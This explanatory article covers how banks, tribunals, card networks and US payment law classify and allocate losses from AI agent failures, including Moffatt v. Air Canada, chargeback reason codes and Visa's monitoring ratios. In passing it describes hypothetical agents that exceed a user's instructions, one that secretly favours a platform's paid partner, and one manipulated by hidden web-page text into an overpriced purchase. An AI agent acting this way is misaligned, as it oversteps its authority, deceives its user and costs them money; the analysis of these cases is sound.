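# How existing dispute categories shape early accountability for AI agent failures

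## How complaints about AI agents become coded records

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a payment credential or a database. Agents shop, book travel, edit files and deal with customers. When an agent gets something wrong, the person who bears the loss usually complains to an institution that predates agents, such as a bank, an insurer, a court or a company's support desk. Someone there files the complaint under a category, and most of these categories were created when humans made the mistakes. The choice of category affects who pays and how much anyone can later learn about what went wrong.

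A Canadian case shows the pattern, though the software in it was only a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after the trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's bereavement page ruled that out. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

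Moffatt did not give the complaint a legal name, and the tribunal member classified it as negligent misrepresentation, a tort much older than chatbots. The claimant has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Only the negligence element comes close to addressing why the chatbot erred, and the tribunal decided it without technical evidence. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. The tribunal found the airline negligent because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

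The ruling lists each fare, charge and tax, so a reader can recalculate the award and find that two ten-dollar errors, both against Moffatt, left it twenty dollars short. It does not explain what caused the chatbot's error. The chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted replies, as the law-firm note McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests, or it may have used AI. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article for Canadian lawyers, quotes an airline spokesperson who said that the chatbot predated generative AI, but the tribunal heard no evidence on the point. The distinction affects the repair, because an employee can quickly correct a scripted sentence, while an error composed by a language model may return in different words. Someone at Air Canada may have known the cause, since a representative told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so that it could update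 the chatbot.

It is understandable that the tribunal did not establish why the software erred. Its statute requires it to be quick, cheap and informal, and Moffatt had no lawyer. Moffatt would almost certainly have lost if the tort had required proof of the cause, and not having to prove it helped make a claim of this size worth bringing.

### The parties around an agent

Moffatt's chatbot only supplied text, and Moffatt made the booking. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) treat this distinction as important because when a system produces only text, a human still has to interpret the output and act on it, which reduces the harm. By contrast, an agent acts on its surroundings directly, observes the result and acts again.

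An AI agent failure also involves more parties. The user gives the instruction. The agent platform is the company that offers the agent to users, and the model developer is the company that trains the underlying model. Sometimes these are the same company. A purchase also involves a merchant, the user's bank and the merchant's bank.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the law firm Goodwin on who carries the risk when agents spend money, contains an example, adapted here. A user asks an agent to book a flight and sets the dates, a price ceiling and a limit of one stop. The agent finds a ticket that meets every condition and pays for it, but the ticket is close to useless because the passenger has only a one-hour connection in which to clear customs and recheck bags.

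This counts as an agent failure, meaning an action, or a failure to act, that harms someone or departs from what the user or operator wanted. It is harder to say whether the agent exceeded its authority. Goodwin's lawyers think the user could dispute the payment as unauthorized, on the ground that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Riedl and Desai explain the agency law concept of implied authority, which is the power to do what the agent "reasonably understands" the task to need. A human agent with a limit of $100 who spends $150 without authority owes the extra $50. Software cannot owe money, so one of the people or companies involved has to bear the loss.

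### What institutions use a category for

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. When people classify a complaint, the category determines which forum hears the case, what evidence people ask for, who bears the loss, and which count the case is added to.

Complaints are routed to a forum before anyone has looked far into the facts. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) observed in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* that the choice of forum also determines what counts as relevant, who takes part, the costs and the possible remedies. Moffatt's case went to small claims as a dispute between a customer and an airline. If an outside firm built the chatbot, that firm was not a party. Lawyers who spoke to National Magazine said that an airline with a faulty AI product could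 bring in the developer as a third party, but would hardly do so over a few hundred dollars. They added that no Canadian court had yet decided whether a developer owes a duty of care to a customer who never bought its product.

The category of a dispute also determines what evidence is needed. Moffatt's screenshot was decisive because negligent misrepresentation requires a statement and someone's reliance on it. For the flight booking, a dispute over authorization requires proof of what the user permitted, and a dispute over quality requires the terms of the ticket. Neither requires anyone to ask what flight data the agent had.

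The tribunal applied the usual measure of loss for a misrepresentation, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the market value, and ordered the airline to pay money but not to repair anything. Felstiner and colleagues had described the same limit in product cases. Some victims want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award only money for unintentional torts, so a demand for safety becomes compensation for one person. The party that pays may also not be the one that erred. Goodwin's lawyers expect the merchant to bear the loss in practice when a cardholder disputes an agent's purchase as not delivered as agreed. For the flight, that would be the airline, even though it sold exactly the ticket the agent chose.

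The Moffatt case appears in several tallies of AI failures under different descriptions. In the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, software classified it (*Incident 639*) as "False or misleading information", with "AI" as the entity that caused it and "Unintentional" as the intent. *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), an entry in the OECD's intergovernmental monitor of AI incidents, attributes the harm to the AI system's "malfunction or erroneous output" in AI-generated text. Riedl and Desai list the case among agents that exceed a user's wishes, which is odd because the chatbot belonged to the airline and Moffatt wanted only a correct answer. Whether the case counts as an AI failure at all depends on what the chatbot was, which the tribunal did not establish.

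### Claim and cause

The claim is what the complainant says went wrong, and the cause is why it went wrong. Moffatt correctly claimed that the airline's website gave false advice. That claim would have been true whether the advice came from a copywriter's carelessness, an outdated policy file or a language model's fabrication.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of agent incidents into three types, an approach adapted from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and learning methods, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as a vague task, a broken tool, or a web page with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Cognitive errors are the agent's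 failures to observe, understand, decide or act properly. System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error that comes just before the harm.

In the flight example, the user's complaint would be the same whatever the cause: "my agent bought me a ticket I can't use." The scaffolding may have stripped the airport details from the search results before the model received them, in which case the platform has a bug to fix. The airline's booking tool may never have supplied the customs requirement. Or the model may have had all the facts but failed to work out that a one-hour connection left too little time for the customs queue, in which case the developer is best placed to improve it. In every version, the user didn't mention connections in the instruction, which could also be considered a cause.

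To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing incident databases lack most of this because they rely on voluntary and largely public reports. Even an investigator with full access may not find a clear cause. After OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. Asking for the cause on a form would not have helped much in that case, at least in the first week.

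### What falls outside the boxes

Bowker and Star studied systems used to classify diseases, race and nursing work, and found that none met the ideal of consistent rules, categories that never overlap, and a place for everything. Their main case is the International Classification of Diseases, which health authorities use to record illness and causes of death. Its first version listed about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the large census sheets used at the time.

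They argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, which they regard as unavoidable but never harmless. Adding more detail does not easily solve this. A 1927 manual on simultaneous causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and a complete guide to filling in the certificate would have run to 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Doctors found the task boring and tended to have favourite codes. Bank staff asked to diagnose agents might do the same.

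Anything that fits no specific category goes into a residual one, such as "other" or "not elsewhere classified". *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) describes using one as discarding information that somebody has judged irrelevant or out of scope. Often the judgment is based on numbers. The standard list of occupations in Australia and New Zealand has 77 residual categories for jobs too rare there to be listed separately. This is sensible for a labour survey, but it makes new things hard to spot because they start out rare. Star's example is AIDS. Doctors at first associated the disease with gay men and even named it accordingly. Puzzling cases among transfusion recipients and health workers, which did not fit that idea of the disease, stayed unclassified for several years.

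An unfamiliar agent failure can also be filed under "other," but it is worse if the failure is misclassified, meaning recorded under a category that does not match what happened or why. A buildup of "other" records is visible, and an analyst may one day sort through them. If a clerk files the one-hour connection as buyer's regret, it becomes indistinguishable from thousands of real cases of buyer's regret, and nobody can find the error by looking at the totals.

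### Harms that never reach a form

A complaint can be coded only if somebody makes it. Felstiner and colleagues divide the path to a dispute into steps. A person must first recognise an experience as an injury (naming), then hold someone else at fault (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). A dispute begins only if the other party refuses, in whole or in part. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos, for example, had long taken it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years. Until they stopped taking it for granted, they did not see it as a disease or blame anyone for it.

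Most injuries drop out early on this path, and few reach the end. The article offers a framework based largely on consumer and legal-needs studies from the 1970s, so it gives no dropout rate that would apply to software. Its reasons why injuries drop out do apply, however. People who blame themselves are less likely to recognise an injury or voice a grievance, and an agent's users may blame themselves because they wrote the instruction. The traveller with the one-hour connection may well conclude, "I should have said two hours", and buy another ticket.

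Some agent failures are invisible to the user. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its platform has a deal with that seller. The shopper sees only a purchase within budget. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that researchers could find injuries the victims had missed by reading documents. For example, a researcher could identify the victims of unfair home loans from the loan documents. An agent's logs might serve the same purpose, if the platform keeps them and lets someone examine them.

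Moffatt was unusual in completing every step, with a screenshot, a death certificate and months of emails. The ruling came fifteen months after the flight. No one knows how many other passengers read the same reply and gave up.

People who do file claims learn to describe the problem in terms the institution will accept. Bowker and Star describe an academic who met with her therapist each year to choose a diagnosis for the insurance form. They settled on obsessive-compulsive, which was serious enough to qualify her for free sessions but would do little harm if it leaked. Goodwin's lawyers expect something similar from people who dislike what an agent bought, since card rules give them an incentive to present dissatisfaction as a failure of delivery or acceptance. The stranded traveller has a stronger complaint, but can get the fare back only under one of the same reason codes, the standard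 labels for the grounds of a card dispute.

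## Which reason code an agent's bad purchase receives

To start a card dispute, the traveller with the one-hour connection would tell the issuer, the bank that supplied the card, what went wrong, either by speaking to a clerk or by filling in a form in the bank's app. The bank then turns the explanation into a reason code. Visa has 25 of these, all listed in *Visa Chargeback Reason Codes*, a reference page from the payment processor TabaPay. Codes that begin with 10 are for fraud, 11 for payments that went through without the bank's electronic approval, 12 for processing errors such as a duplicate charge, and 13 for consumer complaints such as goods that never arrived. Mastercard has merged its older codes into four, according to *MasterCard*, a handbook from the payment company Valitor: 4837 for fraud, 4808 for missing bank approval, 4834 for processing errors and 4853 for cardholder disputes.

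None of these names mentions agents. *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from TinyFish, a company that builds agents, found no agent-specific code in either network's public guides.

Once the issuer has chosen a code, it usually credits the cardholder and takes the money back from the acquirer, which is the merchant's bank. The acquirer then takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest this reversal, called a chargeback, by sending evidence through the acquirer. If the issuer is not persuaded, it can file for pre-arbitration, which gives the acquirer a last chance to accept the loss, and then for arbitration, where Mastercard's or Visa's staff decide. The number of steps can depend on the code. According to ChargebackStop's *Mastercard chargeback rules*, a vendor's guide, an issuer must go through pre-arbitration in most 4853 cases but may skip it for 4837.

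The code also affects who pays. In most online sales the merchant bears the loss unless its evidence defeats the claim, but fraud claims can be an exception. Suresh explains in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, an article for the payment processor Worldpay, that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent has authenticated properly and pays with a correctly issued token, which stands in for the card number. Complaints about the goods still go to the merchant. The traveller's bank might therefore have to pay if it codes the complaint as fraud, but would probably pass the cost to the airline if it codes it as poor service.

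Banks also want customers to keep using the card. In Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026), a research report on Mastercard's website, 76% of issuers saw card use rise among customers who had won a non-fraud dispute. This gives banks a reason to accept the customer's version of events without investigating much further. The agent platform and the model developer have no role in the dispute procedure.

### Fraud, or goods that disappoint

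A cardholder unhappy with an agent's purchase will most likely make one of two claims. The first is that they did not authorize the payment or take part in it. For an online order, this claim falls under Visa's code 10.4, "Other Fraud – Card-Absent Environment". The code is a residual category, as the word "other" suggests, and a very large one. RapidCents' *Visa Chargeback Reason Code 10.4*, a processor's guide, lists stolen cards, account takeovers, purchases by relatives and unfamiliar merchant names on statements among the causes of these disputes. It also cites a Visa survey in which 35% of cardholders said they had mistaken a legitimate payment for fraud.

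Mastercard's equivalent is 4837, "No Cardholder Authorisation". Elavon's *Mastercard transactions*, another processor's guide, calls it a "mass reason code" and says it accounted for 41% of all Mastercard chargebacks in 2024. Mastercard used to have a separate code, 4863, for cardholders who did not recognise a charge. Redo's *The Mastercard chargeback reason codes a Shopify store actually sees* reports that 4863 is missing from the May 2026 edition of Mastercard's guide, and that merchants now argue those cases under 4837. The old distinction would have been useful for disputes over agents' purchases. Someone who told an agent in spring to reorder dog food whenever it ran low may honestly not recognise a payment in autumn, which is different from never having authorised it.

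The other claim is that the goods were wrong, which Visa codes as 13.3, "Not as Described or Defective Merchandise/Services". Mastercard puts this complaint under 4853, which also covers counterfeit goods, refunds that never came and disputed subscriptions, each with a separate entry in the *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023). "As described" means as the merchant described the goods, so what the buyer told an agent to look for is irrelevant.

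### Three bad purchases

The same purchase can therefore receive either code, depending on what the cardholder tells the bank. Here are three invented cases, each with two plausible complaints.

| What happened | What the cardholder tells the bank | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the instruction and bought a water filter for the wrong refrigerator | "I never approved this purchase" | Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837 |
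| The same | "The filter doesn't fit" | Visa 13.3 or Mastercard 4853 |
| Hidden text on a web page manipulated the agent into buying an overpriced charger | "I didn't buy this" | Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837 |
| The same | "This charger isn't what the page promised" | Visa 13.3 or Mastercard 4853 |
| The agent followed its instructions and bought a blazer, which the shopper dislikes | "I don't recognise this charge" | Visa 10.4 or Mastercard 4837 |
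| The same | "It looks nothing like the picture" | Visa 13.3 or Mastercard 4853 |

Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from a company that sells dispute services, sorts agent purchases in much the same way. It puts a purchase based on an agent's reading of a vague instruction under either code, "depending on the claim".

In the filter case, neither complaint is quite right. The shopper gave the agent both the card and the task, so nobody stole anything, and the seller described the filter accurately. No code exists for the accurate complaint, "my agent misread me". If the shopper says that the filter doesn't fit, the merchant can produce the product page and should win. If the shopper says "I never approved this purchase", the merchant has to connect them to an order they did not place themselves, which is harder. The vaguer complaint is therefore better for the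 shopper, who can make it honestly because they may feel that they didn't approve the purchase.

The case of the manipulated agent is closest to ordinary fraud, and code 10.4 would probably get the shopper's money back. But the case would be grouped with thousands of cases of stolen card numbers. The usual remedy for those is a new card, which the shopper could give to the same agent, still just as easy to manipulate. If the seller planted the hidden text, Visa's code 13.5, "Misrepresentation", might fit better, but the shopper would have to know about the text to complain about it.

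The Green Sheet's trade magazine article *Why agentic commerce is creating a new category of dispute* describes cases where nobody stole the card, the merchant may have done nothing wrong, and the agent may have acted as authorized, but the customer still says "I didn't want that." Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reports a similar case from a conference panel. Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, said that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. People regretted purchases long before agents existed, and the normal remedy is to return the item. Suresh thinks merchants can often win when such a complaint becomes a chargeback, but they have to pay to fight each one.

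### What the merchant has to prove

To contest a 10.4 dispute, the merchant has to connect the cardholder to the payment. RapidCents suggests evidence such as account logins, the order's IP address, device data, the delivery address, past orders and the result of any identity check at checkout. Visa also has a formal test for this code, Compelling Evidence 3.0. According to Chargeflow, the merchant needs two earlier undisputed payments, between 120 and 365 days old, that share at least two details with the disputed one, including the IP address or the device ID.

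For a 13.3 dispute, the merchant needs the product page as it appeared on the day of the order, a confirmation that matches it, proof of delivery and the return policy. Most of the evidence described above is irrelevant here, and a merchant that prepares it instead can lose a dispute it should have won.

Device data works as evidence because the buyer is normally using the device. A person who shops from home leaves a home IP address, a distinctive combination of browser settings, and a record of pages viewed and items compared. Many agents instead run on the platform's servers, where they may operate a browser or send the order directly to the shop's software without opening a page. The shop then logs a data centre's IP address and the settings of a machine that isn't the buyer's, and it may have no browsing record. Suresh, whose company sells fraud detection, writes that signals such as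 typing speed and mouse movement are losing their value or disappearing.

This causes problems for Visa's test in both directions. A regular customer who ordered by phone in March and through an agent in September may have no matching IP address or device, so a genuine order fails the test. Two strangers who use the same agent platform may share a server address, so a match could be weak evidence that the same customer placed both orders.

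Visa changed the test for disputes processed from 24 October 2026. The earlier payments may now come from more than one merchant, according to RapidCents, although an acquirer can submit only payments it processed itself. A device ID and a device fingerprint, which is a profile of the machine's settings, no longer count as two details. Chargeflow adds, based on published summaries of the rule, that a login at an agent provider can now count as a detail. That would help in the September example if the shop had stored the login.

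The server problem also shrinks when the agent works inside the shopper's own browser. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened its checkout to such agents on 28 September. An agent can now change the delivery address, apply a discount code and, once the shopper agrees, place the order. Because the order comes from the shopper's own IP address and device, a 10.4 dispute is easier to answer, but these details are little help in determining whether the shopper or the agent picked the wrong filter.

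Shopify announced on 25 November that it would give merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agent orders, as PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026) reports. JPMorgan Chase tries to prevent some agent purchases by blocking agents from shopping with a customer's credit card if the customer has simply given them the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

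A merchant can gather all the evidence a reason code calls for and still have no record of the user's instruction to the agent. According to TinyFish, dispute files have no field for what the user asked, how the agent interpreted it or why it chose one option over another. The issuing bank may also see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Mandates, which are stored and usually signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy, could supply some of the missing information. Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for what a registered agent provider does, according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), but they do not create a separate dispute procedure.

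### How disputes count against a merchant

A merchant that loses a dispute over one filter loses little more than the price of the filter and a fee. Large numbers of disputes bring a further cost, because Visa monitors each merchant's total. Visa (2025) gives the formula in a fact sheet on its Acquirer Monitoring Program:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled payments

Visa calculates this ratio every month for payments made without the physical card, such as online orders. It is based on the number of cases, so a $10 dispute counts the same as a $1,000 one. Since 1 April 2026, Visa has classified a merchant in the United States, Canada, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region as "Excessive" if its ratio is at least 1.5% and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. The ratio limit was previously 2.2%.

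Suppose a shop takes 100,000 online orders a month, and 15% come from agents. Cardholders dispute 7% of the agent orders and 0.6% of the rest. All these numbers are invented. If each dispute counts once and falls in the same month as the order, the ratio is

0.15 × 7% + 0.85 × 0.6% = 1.05% + 0.51% = 1.56%

The shop has 1,560 disputes, of which 1,050 concern agent orders, and it exceeds both limits. Without agents, and with a 0.6% dispute rate on all orders, it would have had 600. A shop half the size with the same rates would not exceed both limits, because its 780 disputes would be below the minimum of 1,500.

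The result in this example depends heavily on the 7% dispute rate for agent orders, which is a guess. If cardholders disputed agent orders at twice the ordinary rate, the blended ratio would be only 0.69%. With 15% of orders coming from agents, the shop would reach the limit only if the agent dispute rate were 6.6%, eleven times the ordinary rate. Chargeflow publishes similar scenarios using inputs it says are made up, and it sells services to merchants who are worried by them. The arithmetic is correct, but it isn't evidence that agent orders cause that many disputes.

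A merchant well below 1.5% can still face fees, because Visa also monitors acquirers. An acquirer is "Above Standard" once the combined ratio for all its merchants reaches 0.5%, and "Excessive" at 0.7%. *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com, lists a fee of $8 for each dispute or fraud report at an excessive merchant. The same fee applies to a merchant with a ratio of only 0.5% if its acquirer is excessive. For the shop in the example, these fees would total about $12,500 a month.

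The choice of code can change the ratio as well. Under Visa's formula, one payment can apparently count twice if the bank both files a fraud report and opens a dispute. If banks coded half of the 1,050 agent disputes as fraud and filed a report for each, the shop's count would rise by 525 to 2,085, and its ratio to about 2.1%, although no additional purchase had gone wrong. A claim that the customer never approved the purchase would then raise the merchant's ratio more than a complaint that the filter doesn't fit, whether or not the merchant won the case.

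Redo's *Visa VAMP thresholds for 2026, and what they mean for Shopify merchants* (2026) warns that a dispute still counts toward the ratio after the merchant has won it. Redo sells services to merchants, but Visa's fact sheet supports the warning. It lists only two exclusions, which are fraud reports that qualify under Compelling Evidence 3.0 and disputes that the parties resolve through pre-dispute tools.

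For many merchants, the sensible response is to refund early. In the example, settling 61 complaints before they became disputes would bring the shop just under both limits. Visa encourages this, and in an April 2026 press release it announced a network for settling complaints before they escalate. Shoppers benefit by getting their money sooner. But an agent's mistake that ends in an early refund does not appear in the dispute figures under any code. The ratio also does not separate agent orders from others, so a shop that does not tag them may notice only that its disputes have gone up.

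### The case for codes that ignore the technology

In a guide for sellers, PayPal defends treating agent purchases like any others. Its seller protection programme depends on "what actually happened in a transaction, not how the purchase was initiated". PayPal reviews whether the customer authorized the payment and whether the item arrived, but does not assess "AI intent or behavior". It thinks agents speed up familiar kinds of fraud without creating new ones. Riedl and Desai likewise think existing ways of handling errors still work when an agent does the buying.

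This approach has several advantages. Cardholders often don't know why an agent bought the wrong thing, and bank clerks know even less. Visa handled about 106 million disputes in 2025, according to figures cited by RapidCents, so nobody will investigate each one. A special code for agents would start arguments about whether a subscription or a browser's autofill counts as an agent. It might also encourage false excuses, like that of the shopper in Suresh's article who claims that the agent "went rogue". The person with the wrong filter mainly wants the money back and, like Moffatt, is better off not having to prove why the software erred.

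The existing codes settle who bears the loss tolerably well for the manipulated agent and the blazer. The victim of the manipulation has a reasonable fraud claim, and the seller of the blazer can show its product page. The filter case is harder because either the merchant pays, despite having sold exactly what the agent ordered, or the shopper pays for an error they did not make. Suresh, who thinks the rules handle fraud reasonably well, finds no clean answer for misread instructions. Courtney Robinson of the financial data company Akoya said on the panel that Kahn covered that "liability is wide open right now". A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. A chargeback cannot produce that result, because it only moves money among the cardholder, the merchant and their banks.

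The codes are much worse at recording causes, even when the money ends up in the right place. Suppose a platform releases an update that makes its agent drop the last letter of model numbers. Over the next month, 500 shoppers receive the wrong filters, cables and batteries from 300 shops. Some tell the bank that they never approved the order, some that the item doesn't fit, and many just send it back. The banks record a few more disputes under codes 10.4 and 13.3, and each shop sees one or two. All 500 shoppers might get a full refund without anyone noticing that their orders went wrong for the same reason.

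The codes were designed to settle payments, and some of the information they leave out exists elsewhere. PayPal's fraud tools look for signs of "non-human behavior", so the company may know that an agent placed an order even though the claim type does not record it. Since March 2026, merchants on Shopify's own payment service have been able to read issuer memos, in which the bank explains why it opened a chargeback or decided it for the cardholder. Shopify's *Issuer memos now available for disputes* (2026) recommends using them to improve evidence for future cases. If a shopper told the bank about the agent, a memo might mention it, but the memo would go to the merchant, who cannot repair the agent.

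Neutral codes can also be more specific than the ones on cards. Adyen's *Dispute reason codes and defense requirements*, a payment processor's reference page, lists the codes for ACH, the American system for payments directly from bank accounts. Code R10 covers customers who say the company had no authorization to take money, while R11 covers those who say the payment did not follow the terms of their authorization. A card code like R11 would suit the shopper with the wrong filter, who did let the agent buy something, without needing to mention AI. But it would not show whether the agent misread something, was manipulated, or received a badly worded request.

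An "other" category would probably achieve less. The lender Affirm has one for complaints that fit none of its standard categories, but Adyen lists the same defence requirements for it as for goods that the customer refused or never received. A merchant who followed those requirements would respond to a complaint about an agent's mistake with proof of delivery.

Suresh's proposal to track each agent's return and chargeback rates across many merchants with an agent ID is more promising, though its purpose is mainly commercial. After the faulty update, these rates could show within weeks that one agent's purchases had started to go wrong, even if the banks kept using codes 10.4 and 13.3. Someone at the platform would then have to find the cause.

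## When an agent's purchase counts as authorized

Reason codes are part of the card networks' private rules. Cardholders in the United States also have rights under federal law, which depend mainly on whether someone with authority made the payment. If someone did, the cardholder usually has to pay; otherwise, the bank has to absorb most of the loss or recover it elsewhere.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to a payment card and tells it to buy one water bottle for $30. The agent orders a hundred, and the shop charges $3,000. The user let the agent shop, so this isn't theft, but the user never agreed to buy the other 99 bottles. The US law firm FBT Gibbons, in an article on payment rules for agents, describes such disputes as "authorized access combined with disputed execution". A test based only on whether the payment was authorized can't divide the charge, even though it would seem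 natural to hold the user responsible for one bottle and someone else for the rest.

### A hundred bottles instead of one

If the agent paid with a debit card, the purchase falls under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports such a transfer quickly often loses no more than $50. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has already told the bank that this person is no longer allowed to make transfers. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable when a relative or colleague who was given access goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

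As far as the bank is concerned, the user therefore probably owes all $3,000. Goodwin's lawyers read the rule the same way for AI agents. The user could have escaped liability by warning the bank, but had no reason to until the order had gone through. The bank only needs to know that the user gave the agent access, not whether the instruction was for one bottle or a hundred.

The user could counter that Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organization, so the person with access would have to be the agent platform. A bank could reply that the software is just a tool the consumer uses to pay, which also makes the payment authorized. The user might have a better argument if the bank issues a payment token directly to the platform, because the user may then never have handed over a means of access, and the exclusion wouldn't apply. But the user would still have to show that they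 got no benefit from the purchase, which is difficult when a hundred bottles have been delivered to their home.

FBT Gibbons is less comfortable with the result than Goodwin. In its example, an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and the consumer loses the protection they rely on for other electronic payments. The firm is only partly right to blame a law written for a "two-party world", since the commentary on relatives and colleagues shows that regulators did consider a third person who overspends. They also had a good reason to protect the bank, which cannot see what a cardholder privately told somebody else. But people who lend a card to a relative know whom they are trusting and can ask for the money back. Someone who uses a shopping agent can hardly judge how reliable it is, and the company that could test it has no part in the dispute with the bank.

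Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Under its broader notion of authority, use is unauthorized only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Actual authority is what the cardholder granted, in this case the purchase of one bottle. Implied authority might extend to paying for delivery. Apparent authority depends on what the merchant can reasonably believe from the cardholder's behavior.

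A shop that receives valid card details and an order for a hundred bottles cannot tell that the user wanted only one. Goodwin's lawyers think that the apparent authority standard "arguably covers" an agent that exceeds its actual authority. Their caution is sensible, because under agency law an agent normally cannot create its own apparent authority, and the shop may have had no contact with the cardholder except through the agent.

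Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute a charge, whether or not the purchase was authorized, for goods that neither they nor someone they designated accepted, or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The commentary lists delivery of the wrong quantity as an example, but the relevant agreement is the one with the merchant, and the shop sent the number of bottles that the agent ordered. The user could refuse the parcel and say that they never accepted the goods, but the shop would probably reply that a buyer cannot reject goods that match the order. The user's position might be even worse for a digital product, such as a software licence, because the agent could take delivery itself and the merchant could argue that the user's designee had accepted the product.

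Goodwin nevertheless thinks this right makes it easier for credit card users to back out of an agent's purchase, at the merchant's expense. The conference panel that PYMNTS covered in November 2026 also noted that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. A debit cardholder can still ask for a chargeback under the network's reason codes, but cannot rely on Regulation E for it. The user's loss may therefore depend on which card they gave the agent.

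Businesses that pay by bank transfer have less protection. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or digital signature. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment order even if nobody authorized it. An exception protects customers when an outsider breaks in without help from anyone or anything under their control. An agent that uses credentials the company gave it is not an outsider, so a company whose agent paid for a hundred bottles would normally bear the loss.

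Article 4A contains something close to the missing middle answer. Some security procedures are meant to catch errors, such as a payment for more than the sender intended. If the company followed such a procedure but the bank did not, and the bank would have caught the error by following it, the company does not have to pay the excess. This rule clearly helps a company whose agent typed $3,000 when the invoice was for $30. It may not help with the hundred bottles, because the payment matched the invoice and the mistake was in the order.

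Companies can also limit the damage by giving the agent a restricted card. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes cards for AI agents that allow a single transaction or a recurring budget. It also points out that an agent can stay within a corporate card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. A $50 limit would have stopped the agent from buying the hundred bottles, but not from buying one $45 bottle in the wrong size.

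None of these protections may apply if the agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons discusses x402, a system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a request immediately without a human and has no chargebacks. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transactions, but most do so only when a court or government agency requires it. The user with the hundred bottles would have to rely on the shop to agree to a refund.

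### What Visa and Mastercard require

The card networks also sort payments into two categories, and an agent's purchase may fit neither. FBT Gibbons explains that the cardholder starts one kind of payment, while a merchant starts the other later with stored card details, as for a subscription. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy a bottle once the price drops below $25, and three weeks later it finds one at a shop the user has never heard of. The payment may fail because the user is not there to enter a code that the bank may text. It doesn't qualify as a merchant's payment either, because those must carry an identifier from an earlier payment that the cardholder approved, and the user has never paid this shop.

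Visa addressed part of this problem in 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, its public rulebook had express provisions for agent payments by April, requiring identity checks to Visa's specifications and payment by token. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to 18 April and describes it as covering automated purchases based on predetermined criteria. Goodwin's summary adds that the agent platform must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, another issue of the agent company's newsletter, mentions a requirement to keep order confirmations for 120 days.

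How much these rules help with the bottles depends on whether the platform turned "one bottle" into a limit that software can enforce. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* reports that Visa promised spending limits, mandatory approvals and a restriction to approved retailers when it and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to pay with customers' cards. Most people would notice an approval screen that showed a hundred bottles and a total of $3,000. But a spending limit of $5,000 or a maximum price of $30 per item would let the order through.

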